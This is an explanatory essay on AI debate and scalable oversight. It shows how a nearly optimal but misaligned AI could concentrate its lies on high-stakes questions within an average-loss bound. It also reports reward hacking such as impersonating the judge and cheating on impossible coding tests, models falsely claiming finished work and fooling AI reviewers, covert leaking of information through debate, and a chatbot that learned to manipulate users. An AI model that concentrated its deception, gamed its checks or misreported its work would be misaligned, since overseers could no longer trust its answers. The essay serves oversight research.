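# How a nearly optimal but misaligned AI could concentrate its remaining errors on high-stakes questions

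## Oversight games and the error that training leaves behind

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to an AI system whose work its supervisors cannot fully check. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually use feedback to train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, and each answer gets a score determined by the verdict of a *judge*, which can be a human or a model. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Over many rounds, the model settles into a *policy*, which is the way it responds to every question it might receive.

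A judge who sometimes cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will reward whatever looks right, and a capable model can learn the difference between looking right and being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its only judge, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was less than a third complete, and almost always by the 60% mark.

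In mathematics, a developer can check the answer key, notice the decline and stop. There is no answer key for whether a large change to a payment system is safe to ship or whether a research plan is sound, and these are the tasks where people most want models that are better than their judges.

### Debate as help for the judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the judge with a second model as capable as the first. In this zero-sum game, both models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

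*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with software. The first debater submits a long, complicated piece of code. The second acts as reviewer and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step on that input. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to an outside library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

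Debate is an *oversight game*, a training set-up in which a judge weaker than the models decides their rewards. How much the second model, the critic, helps depends on the judge. In the mathematics experiment, adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing. This required a word limit on the critic, which otherwise learned to win almost every round by writing at length. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but still endorsed some. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but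 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people overcome mistaken prior beliefs, but in most settings it gave weaker models no comparable gain, and it sometimes lowered their accuracy.

### Exact and approximate equilibrium

The theoretical case for debate concerns the policies that training ends up producing. In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a state in which no player could do better by changing its own policy while the other player's policy stays the same. The hope is that the models answer honestly in every equilibrium of a well-designed oversight game. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the players are choosing policies, and that one policy fixes a player's behaviour in all debates at once. Whether a policy is part of an equilibrium therefore depends on its expected reward over all the questions, not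 on its reward in any single debate.

At an exact equilibrium, no player can gain anything by changing policy. If the model answers one training question badly, and could answer it better without getting worse on any others, the game is not at equilibrium, however rare the question is. At an *approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than a small stated amount by changing policy. The model can then answer the rare question badly, as long as it would gain no more than that amount by answering better.

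Real training can reach only an approximate equilibrium, partly because the game is so large. Each move in a debate is a piece of text, and *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible moves at N = 2ⁿ, where n is the length of a response and can run to hundreds or thousands. A method that has to list every move would never finish. Learning methods don't need the list, but they only approach equilibrium. For one such method, the gain a player still misses per round after T rounds shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / T). With n = 1,000 and ignoring constants, reducing the missed gain to 0.01 takes about seven million rounds. Halving it again takes four times as many, and it never reaches zero. Even this rate assumes a helper that can instantly find the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, noise included, which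 nobody training a language model has.

Actual training uses gradient descent, which makes small changes to the model's internal numbers in whatever direction currently raises the reward. Buhl and colleagues consider exact convergence unattainable this way. Gradient descent can stall at a policy that only a large change would improve. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them.

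The experiments fit this picture, with a complication. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate training levelled off at about 75% accuracy on held-out problems. A model trained directly on the true answers reached 77%, and the model with a lone judge peaked at 73%. The researchers could not explain why debate stopped short. But the model trained on true answers still got nearly a quarter of the problems wrong, so most of the mistakes had nothing to do with debate, and a good part of any leftover error is probably lack of skill.

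Training can also fail to reach even an approximate equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a version of debate close to the one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse. One player's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend, and the other player's policy hardly changed. Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient descent can learn. They also concede that their models were small, their debates shallow and their computing power limited, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems. It does show that a developer can't assume the right rules will produce an approximate equilibrium.

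### An average over questions

The amount that an approximate equilibrium leaves open is an average. Write μ for the *training distribution*, which records how often each kind of question x occurs in training, and V(x) for the reward that a policy earns on x against its current opponent. Training tries to raise

E[V] = Σₓ μ(x) · V(x),

the reward on each question multiplied by the question's frequency, summed over all questions. A policy's *loss* is the distance between this sum and the best value the policy could have reached. The *loss budget*, written ε, is the largest average loss that a policy can carry and still count as nearly optimal.

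A question's contribution to the sum depends only on how often the question comes up and how the judge scores the answer. The real-world consequences of a wrong answer don't affect the sum unless the developer changes the rewards or the frequencies to account for them. A mistake about a film's release date and a mistake about a drug dose count equally against the policy if the two questions are equally common and the judge marks both answers down equally.

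### What the best available theorem guarantees

*Prover-estimator debate*, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the sharpest statement of what near-optimal play achieves. It is designed so that a dishonest debater gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, the argument reaches a claim small enough for a human to judge. In the software example, the prover would supply tests for its code, and the estimator would say how far it trusts each one. The estimator never has to find the bug. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen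 and Irving, 2025) compares its position to that of someone reviewing one giant function, who can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where they are.

Theorem 6.2 in the July 2026 version of the work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues states that, under two conditions, every α-approximate equilibrium of this game satisfies

P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε, whenever α < ε/ρ^(d+1).

The symbols have these meanings:

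- A(x) is the prover's answer to question x, L(x) is the correct answer, and P is the probability over questions that come up with the frequencies in μ.
- α is the most that either player could still gain by changing policy. The equilibrium here is of the leader-follower kind, in which the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator responds to it.
- d is the depth of the argument, meaning the number of times the prover can break a claim into smaller ones.
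- ρ measures the stability of arguments. If each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, so a small ρ means a robust argument. (Buhl and colleagues use the same letter for something unrelated, the most that a single decision can cost.)
- ε is the loss budget, as a share of the reward that honest play secures. An honest prover with a stable argument can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), and α has to stay below a fraction ε of that.

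The two conditions are provability and stability. Provability means that a single policy available to the prover answers the question and all the subclaims correctly. Stability means that the argument meets the limit set by ρ at every step the debate could reach. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions.

For example, a claim might say that most published studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being discredited, while the conclusion is certain to be overturned. The second probability is four times the first, so ρ = 4.

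Arguments of this type, which combine many separate pieces of evidence, suit the protocol well, but chains of dependent steps suit it less. Beth Barnes, who first described the buried-flaw problem, objected in a comment on the 2025 post that its stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since found an error in the original theorem and corrected the definition of stability. Under the new definition, a claim that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has ρ = q. The condition no longer excludes such arguments, but they are harder to handle because the theorem raises ρ to the power d + 1.

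Even with favorable parameter values, training must come very close to optimal. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the threshold for α is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, in a game whose final round alone can have a payoff of up to 1. The theorem allows its conditions to fail on roughly one question in 25,600, and it still leaves room for an error rate of 5ε, or 5%. Two of those five percentage points cover questions where provability or stability fails, one covers the estimator's limited computing power, and two come from the slack α in training.

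Suppose that 1% of the training questions are high-stakes, in the sense that a wrong answer would do serious harm. Out of 10,000 questions, 100 are high-stakes, and the theorem allows up to 499 wrong answers. A prover that gets all 100 high-stakes questions wrong and the other 9,900 right has an accuracy of 99%, and could get another 399 wrong while staying within the bound. Lowering ε doesn't guarantee any correct answers to high-stakes questions until 5ε falls to their share of the total. Guaranteeing that at least nine in ten of them are answered correctly would require ε = 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller, and α would also have to be fifty times smaller.

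Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold on average, not in the worst case, and suspect that any analysis of this kind would have the same limitation. Buhl and colleagues base their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, on the same sort of bound, so they confine it to a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. Their main fear is that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, will give harmful answers in just the cases where the judge cannot catch them. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging the errors that matter most, in which case the errors that slip through would be harmless. The bound of 5ε is the same either way, so safety depends on which questions get wrong answers, and the theorem does not determine that.

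## Why a fixed loss budget does most harm when it is concentrated

The worst outcome that a bound on average loss allows comes from a policy that uses its loss budget on the most damaging lies. Finding that policy is an allocation problem simple enough to solve by hand.

### The allocation problem

Let a(x) be the probability that the policy gives a dishonest answer to question x. It is 0 if the policy always answers x honestly and 1 if it always lies. Whether a lie is worth its cost depends on how common x is in training, μ(x), and on these quantities:

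- ν(x), the *deployment distribution*, records how often x comes up when people use the model.
- s(x), the *stakes*, is the harm that a wrong answer to x does.
- c(x), the *expected penalty*, is the training reward that the policy loses on average by lying on x. If the judge notices the lie half the time and then withholds a reward of 1, c(x) is 0.5.

The policy chooses a(x) for every question so as to make

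Σₓ ν(x) · s(x) · a(x)

as large as possible, while keeping

Σₓ μ(x) · c(x) · a(x) ≤ ε.

The AI maximises the average harm per question in use, but it has to limit the average loss that its lies add in training.

This set-up simplifies a good deal. It gives the policy the most hostile goal, in which the policy gains exactly what its overseers lose. It ignores mistakes from lack of skill, which would use up some of the budget. It also assumes that the policy answers a question the same way in training and in use. A model that could tell training from use would be more dangerous, because it could behave perfectly in training and lie only in use.

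### The threshold rule

Suppose the policy lies on question x, and consider moving a small amount of loss, δ, from x to another question y. To free up δ, the policy has to lower a(x) by δ/(μ(x)c(x)), which reduces the harm by δ · ν(x)s(x)/(μ(x)c(x)). Spending δ on y adds harm of δ · ν(y)s(y)/(μ(y)c(y)). The move pays whenever this ratio is higher for y than for x, unless the policy already lies on y every time. When no profitable moves remain, the policy lies on x if

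ν(x)s(x) / (μ(x)c(x)) > t

and answers honestly if the ratio is below t. On questions exactly at the threshold it lies part of the time, to use up whatever budget is left. A larger ε lowers t. The value of t is also the extra harm, per unit of loss, that the policy could do with a slightly larger budget. *Strategic concentration* means placing errors in this way, where they do most for the policy's own goal per unit of training loss.

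Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem. A traveller has a bag that holds a limited weight and can fill it with any amount of each of several powders. The best plan is to pack the powder with the highest value per kilogram until it runs out, then the next best, until the bag is full. Here harm corresponds to value and training loss to weight. The problem is much harder to solve exactly when each item must be packed whole or left behind, but a policy can lie on any fraction of a class of questions, so the easier version applies.

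The same rule appears in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. A tester wants to detect a signal as often as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The lemma shows that the best test raises the alarm whenever an observation is sufficiently more likely with the signal than without it. If each lie is treated as an alarm, the detection rate corresponds to the policy's harm and the false-alarm rate to its loss, each as a share of what it would be if the policy lied on every question.

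### A worked example

Suppose questions fall into three classes, each as common in training as in use (μ = ν), and ε = 0.001. Routine questions, such as a film's release date, make up 98%. Another 1.9% are hard to judge, and lies on them raise the policy's loss only a third as much as lies on routine questions. The remaining 0.1% are high-stakes, such as whether a change to a payment system is safe to ship. A wrong answer to a routine question does one unit of harm.

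| Class | Share of questions | Stakes | Expected penalty | Loss from lying on the whole class | Harm from lying on the whole class | Harm per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.882 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| Hard to judge | 1.9% | 5 | 0.3 | 0.0057 | 0.095 | 16.7 |
| High-stakes | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1 | 2,000 |
| All questions | 100% | – | – | 0.8882 | 2.075 | 2.3 |

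A policy that lies at random, at the same rate in every class, can lie on at most 0.001/0.8882 of all questions, or about 0.11%, without exceeding the loss budget. The harm is 0.0023 per question.

A policy that follows the threshold rule starts with the high-stakes class. Lying on every question in that class uses 0.0005 of the loss budget, which is half, and causes harm of 1. The other half allows lies on about 9% of the questions in the hard-to-judge class, which adds harm of 0.008. The total harm is 1.008 per question, about 430 times the harm from random lying.

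Out of a million questions, the random liar gets about 1,130 wrong and the concentrated liar about 2,670, so both are more than 99.7% accurate. In Neyman–Pearson terms, the concentrated liar incurs 0.11% of the loss and does 49% of the harm that it would by lying on everything.

Training closer to the optimum helps less than one might expect. The next table gives the harm per question for different budgets.

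| Loss budget ε | Harm from random lying | Harm from concentrated lying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0234 | 1.099 | 47 |
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 1.008 | 430 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 1.000 | 860 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.200 | 860 |

Cutting the budget ε from 0.01 to 0.001 removes 90% of the harm from random lying but only 8% of the harm from concentrated lying. The AI can still lie on every high-stakes question until ε falls below 0.0005, the loss from lying on all of them. Below that, the harm from concentrated lying falls in proportion to the budget. The budget would have to shrink to about 0.0000012 for concentrated lying to do as little harm as random lying does at ε = 0.001.

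### Stakes, weak judges and rarity

The ratio in the threshold rule is the product of s(x), 1/c(x) and ν(x)/μ(x). The AI is therefore more likely to lie on a question if a wrong answer does a lot of harm, if the judge seldom penalises wrong answers to it, or if the question is rarer in training than in use.

In the example, nearly all the extra harm from concentrating lies comes from differences in stakes. If every question had the average stakes of 2.075 and the penalties stayed the same, the policy would put all its lies in the hard-to-judge class and do only three times as much harm as a random liar. If instead every lie carried the average penalty of 0.888 and the stakes stayed the same, concentration would still multiply the harm by about 428. Stakes matter more here because the example's numbers make them vary by a factor of 1,000, while penalties vary only by a factor of 3. Penalties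 could vary just as much as stakes. If the judge caught only one high-stakes lie in a thousand, the harm per unit of loss in that class would be 500 times higher than in the table.

When high-stakes questions are rare, lying on all of them adds little to the loss. Suppose they were ten times as common and each had a tenth of the stakes, so that the class as a whole mattered as much as before. Lying on all of them would then add 0.005 to the loss. The budget would allow lying on only a fifth of them, and the harm would drop from 1.008 to 0.2. A given total harm therefore takes less loss when it is concentrated in a few questions. Rarity doesn't raise a question's ratio when μ = ν, because the frequencies cancel. But if high-stakes questions are ten times rarer in training than in use, their ratio is ten times higher.

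### Policies with other goals

A misaligned policy may gain from wrong answers even if its goal is not to harm its overseers. Let g(x) be its gain from a wrong answer to x. The threshold rule still holds with g in place of s, but the harm now depends on how closely g follows the stakes.

A policy that gains equally from every lie will tell as many as the loss budget allows. It puts them all in the hard-to-judge class, where each lie adds the least loss, and does harm of 0.017 per question, about seven times as much as random lying. A policy that gains only from slanting routine answers, for instance to promote a product in shopping advice, puts all its lies on routine questions. It does harm of 0.0011 per question, less than half as much as random lying. So deliberately concentrating errors can do less harm than making them at random.

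The figure of 1.008 is therefore an upper limit on the harm that any policy within the budget can do, whatever its goals. Only a policy whose gains rise with the stakes comes close to it. There is some reason to expect such gains, because a policy that seeks money, access or influence will find most of them in the decisions that matter most to people. But a developer who could show that a model's unintended goals were unrelated to the stakes could justify a much lower estimate.

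### Errors that cost nothing

The threshold rule divides by c(x), so the case where c(x) is zero needs separate treatment. If the judge never penalises a wrong answer to x, lying on x uses none of the budget. A policy that gains anything by the lie will then tell it every time, even if ε = 0. These errors are *unpenalised*, while errors that use up part of ε are *budgeted*.

More training reduces budgeted errors, because the policy can gain reward by correcting them. Unpenalised errors can remain even after perfect training, because a policy can make them and still be exactly optimal. Penalising them requires a better judge or an oversight game that exposes them to the judge. Perfect training would remove only two of the five parts of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 5ε bound, the two that come from slack in training.

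An average penalty can hide unpenalised errors. The high-stakes class in the example has an expected penalty of 0.5, which could mean either that the judge catches any given lie half the time, or that it always catches lies on half the questions and never on the other half. In the second case, a perfectly trained policy can lie on half the class without penalty and do harm of 0.5 per question, about half the worst total in the example. A developer who measured only the average penalty for the class could not tell the two cases apart.

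Sometimes the penalty is negative because the judge prefers the wrong answer, as happened when Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate the judge. The optimal policy then gives the wrong answer, and a policy that answers honestly has to use some of its loss budget.

### The economics of saving up a lie

Economists have studied a similar problem. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. Because only actions can show reliability, someone who wants to be trusted benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies the idea to politics and includes spies among its examples. An enemy has a reason to behave like a friend, because doing so creates better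 opportunities later.

When decisions differ in importance, a hostile adviser has reason to save its lies for the important ones. Suppose a client will consult the adviser on ten decisions worth 1 each and then on one worth 50, but will ignore it after discovering a lie. Lying on the first decision gains the adviser 1 and gives up the chance of gaining 50, so it does better to tell the truth ten times and lie on the eleventh decision.

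A shrewd client will expect this and distrust the eleventh piece of advice, which makes waiting less attractive. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) summarises earlier work showing that, in the equilibria of such games, the hostile adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. The paper analyses a two-period version in which a biased adviser wants the same decision whatever the facts. In the last period, the adviser has no reputation left to protect and always gives the self-serving report. Lying then carries no penalty, as for a trained policy where c(x) = 0. In the first period, concern for the second makes the biased adviser's reports less biased.

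Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, let one party choose how much is at stake in each period. The party with hidden motives receives the advice and acts on it, so the parallel with a deceptive AI is loose. They find that when the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow. Leaving the larger decisions for later gives a biased party a reason to behave well early. Good conduct in small matters still earns some trust, because biased parties sometimes give themselves away, but some of it is a response to the larger decisions ahead.

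A trained policy and these advisers face different penalties for lying. An adviser who lies risks losing future influence, and how much that matters depends on which decisions are still to come and what the client already believes. For a policy in training, lying on x adds μ(x)c(x) to the loss, however the policy behaves on other questions. It does not have to earn trust before it can lie, and a judge who scores each answer separately does not become more suspicious as the stakes rise. One discovered lie can also end an adviser's career, whereas penalising a lie in training makes similar lies somewhat less likely. Reputation in Sobel's sense matters again after release, when a developer might withdraw a model because of a single disaster.

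*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) later extended Sobel's model to a case closer to training, in which insiders and market gurus have private information that is itself unreliable. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so the public cannot be sure that a false announcement was a lie. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly and never be fully found out. Developers face the same difficulty with a model that gets 0.27% of its answers wrong, because it looks like a very good model that occasionally makes mistakes.

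### Slack within a single question

The allocation problem concerns slack across questions, while *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies slack within one question. The agent in the paper has a task objective, such as winning the debate, and a latent objective, which the oversight game is not designed to assess. It picks the strategy with the best weighted sum of the two objectives from those whose expected task performance on the question reaches a fixed floor. The paper calls this *task-admissible latent optimisation*.

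As in the allocation problem, an agent pursues a hidden aim under a limit on lost performance, but here the limit applies to each question separately, so the agent cannot make up for failures on important questions by doing well on easy ones. Suppose that in the three-class example the expected loss could not exceed 0.001 on any question. The policy could then lie on a high-stakes question only 0.2% of the time, and the worst possible harm would be 0.0034 per question instead of 1.008. However, checking this limit would require many trials of every question, including the rarest, whereas a modest random sample is enough to estimate an average.

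Holland and colleagues analyse an agent whose hidden aim is to reveal, through its messages, something the task did not ask about. This aim does not involve wrong answers. For example, a debater might have to establish that a bridge is unsafe while also wanting to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. There are many sound arguments that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can choose those that suggest poor maintenance.

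One example is a search through a long list for any one of several marked entries. A hidden fact determines which half of the list contains three quarters of the marked entries. A program that looks at entries at random and returns the first marked one it finds is always correct, but the half its answer comes from is evidence about the hidden fact. A program that knows the fact can pass on more evidence by looking slightly more often in one half. Its answers are still correct, so a judge who checks only correctness would not penalise it.

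Their main results concern an earlier form of debate with cross-examination. One debater works through a long calculation and, at each step, reports the probability that the next digit is a 1. The other debater, the cross-examiner, makes its own estimate from repeated samples and can stop the debate if the reported figure looks wrong. The judge then checks only the disputed step. Because both debaters estimate from samples, the cross-examiner must tolerate small differences. The reporting debater can exploit this by shifting every figure by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the hidden fact.

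Holland and colleagues prove that, if the shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that an honest run of the calculation would give. Meanwhile, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about the hidden fact. However, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400 even for a calculation that is fairly insensitive to errors in single steps. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the proof shows little about short debates. The results are purely mathematical, and the researchers did not train a model to behave this way.

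The paper's partial remedy is to let the cross-examiner challenge the average deviation over the last W steps as well as a single report. Averaging over many steps cancels most random error but leaves a consistent shift in place. The check catches shifts as small as about 1/(d√W), where 1/d is roughly the error that the calculation can tolerate at each step. Without this check, shifts of up to 1/(16d) are undetectable, so it begins to narrow that range when W exceeds 256. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of leaking information.

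### Whether training would find the worst allocation

One objection is that gradient descent does not solve the knapsack problem of fitting the most harm into a loss budget of 0.001. Training discourages every error that lowers the reward, and the leftover loss is whatever remains when the developer stops. To reach the worst allocation, a policy would need a goal that high-stakes lies advance, the ability to recognise high-stakes questions, and some idea of how much each lie adds to the training loss. It would also have to keep lying on those questions while training discouraged it.

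A policy can concentrate harm without identifying high-stakes questions perfectly. Suppose it recognises only half of them and wrongly flags nine routine questions for every high-stakes question it flags. If it lies only on flagged questions, its loss budget lets it lie on 23% of them. The harm is still 0.12 per question, about 50 times the harm from random lying.

Errors can also concentrate on high-stakes questions without any strategy. In a crude model of training, the policy starts by lying on every question and learns about each class separately. Lying in each class declines at a speed proportional to the loss from lying on the whole class. That loss is 1,764 times larger for routine questions than for high-stakes ones, because routine questions are so much more common. By the time the average loss has fallen to 0.001, the policy has stopped lying on routine questions and lies on about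 9% of the hard-to-judge ones, but it still lies on 92% of the high-stakes ones. The harm is 0.93 per question, close to the worst case, although nothing in the process responded to stakes.

That picture is probably too pessimistic. Real models do not start out lying on every question, and they do not learn each class of question in isolation. Honesty learned on routine questions may carry over to rare ones. How far it carries over is an empirical matter, and an average loss of 0.001 is possible whether or not it does.

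The objection is therefore valid against treating 1.008 as a forecast. But a safety argument that relies on the average bound alone still fails, because the bound permits the worst allocation whether or not training tends to produce it. A developer who claims that the harm will be closer to 0.0023 needs separate evidence about how the errors that remain after training are distributed across questions.

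## Why errors gather where the judge is weakest

Which errors remain after training depends partly on which ones the judge can see. The expected penalty c(x) captures this. If the judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails, then

c(x) = P(pass | honest answer to x) − P(pass | dishonest answer to x).

The penalty can therefore be small either because the judge passes dishonest answers whose flaws are hard to see, or because it fails honest answers that look like poor work. For example, a model that truthfully says "I couldn't get this to run" may earn nothing. If a false claim of success passes more often than that admission, c(x) is negative, and training teaches the model to make the false claim.

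A judge's average accuracy can conceal the questions it consistently gets wrong, just as an average penalty can conceal the questions on which an AI errs. A judge who is wrong at random one time in ten still favours honesty on every question, but one who is always wrong on the same tenth of questions rewards the wrong answer to each of them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions.

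Even if every penalty is positive, training removes some errors much faster than others. Suppose a policy starts out answering 10% of questions wrongly, and the judge notices half of these errors 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error at a rate proportional to the chance that the judge notices it. By the time training has removed 99% of the obvious errors, 60% of the subtle ones remain. The policy now gets about 3% of questions wrong, and 98% of its errors are subtle. The judge sees errors in 0.34% of answers, down from 5%, so the error rate appears to have fallen by 93%, when it has actually fallen by 70%.

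Nothing in this process requires the model to know what the judge will miss, or to want anything.

### The argument applied to AI research, and the rates behind it

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI agents that carry out safety research. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective, they could produce a convincing case that a dangerous new model is safe. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one. Training on human approval makes the agents' work look right to reviewers, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook.

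Reviewers also miss mistakes made by human researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because they may not resemble human ones. For instance, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming the file "scheming_test.py". A reviewer looking for typical human mistakes might never check the file name. Agents also produce work faster than people can read it carefully, and they may come to rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

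In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give up the idea. But if a safety assessment is wrong, developers could discover the mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues support the claim that current models already make errors of this general type with two rates from system cards, the reports developers publish on their evaluations of a new model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of attempts.

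OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives the same 29%, from tests by Apollo Research, which checks AI models for deception. The rates for the earlier GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 7% and 10%. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests of covert action. This pattern fits the formula for c(x), because only a false answer could pass as a success on an impossible task. However, GPT-5.5 also wrote fairly clearly in 22% of samples that it might be undergoing an alignment test, so its good behaviour on the other tests may be partly a response to being tested.

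The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reprints the Anthropic table that contains the 45% figure. The table covers five models with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
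| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is what 40 attempts each would produce, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is large, which suggests that the model can usually recognise cheating and avoid it. Telling a model not to cheat does not always help. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, has the same coding figures for that model and Opus 4.6, and adds results for impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of attempts under a neutral prompt and in 31.6% when told not to.

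These rates show that models often produce apparent success instead of reporting failure, but not that errors gather where judges are weak. The testers knew that every task was impossible, so they could catch every false claim. Showing that errors gather where judges are weak would require comparing tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are hard to check.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives an informal account of working with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The author found that the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check. They usually skipped the harder parts, where nobody would immediately notice the omission. When the author asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they promptly said that they had not.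 The author doubts that the models were sabotaging anything, and attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded skipping the parts where failure would have been obvious.

The author also used other copies of the same models as reviewers, and the write-ups sometimes fooled them, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact form of cheating to look for. The reviewers' scores had a surprisingly weak relationship to real progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This is one person's experience with unusually hard and autonomous work, and the author expected the behaviour to be much rarer in ordinary programming. The author saw about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year for comparable work, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

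Later system cards are compatible with that forecast. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unmentioned. It also reports that the model sometimes reasoned about how its outputs would be graded, which seemed to affect its behaviour modestly. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Because flawed code is fairly easy to check and misplaced confidence is not, one would expect failures to mention flawed code to disappear first. But the findings on code and confidence come from different tests of different models, and other explanations are possible.

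### Learning which users to manipulate

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that training can find a judge's weak spots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from its own users, whom they simulated with other language models. They built four environments with a total of 128,000 different opening situations.

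| Environment | Situation | What users rate highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful temptation, such as drug use | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
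| Politics | A user asks about a contested topic | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every situation. Williams and colleagues trained it further with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each conversation, while more common methods need comparisons between two answers. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and KTO adjusted it using the conversations with especially good or bad ratings before the next round. Training stopped when the ratings stopped rising. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though KTO could find them only through random variation in the chatbot's answers.

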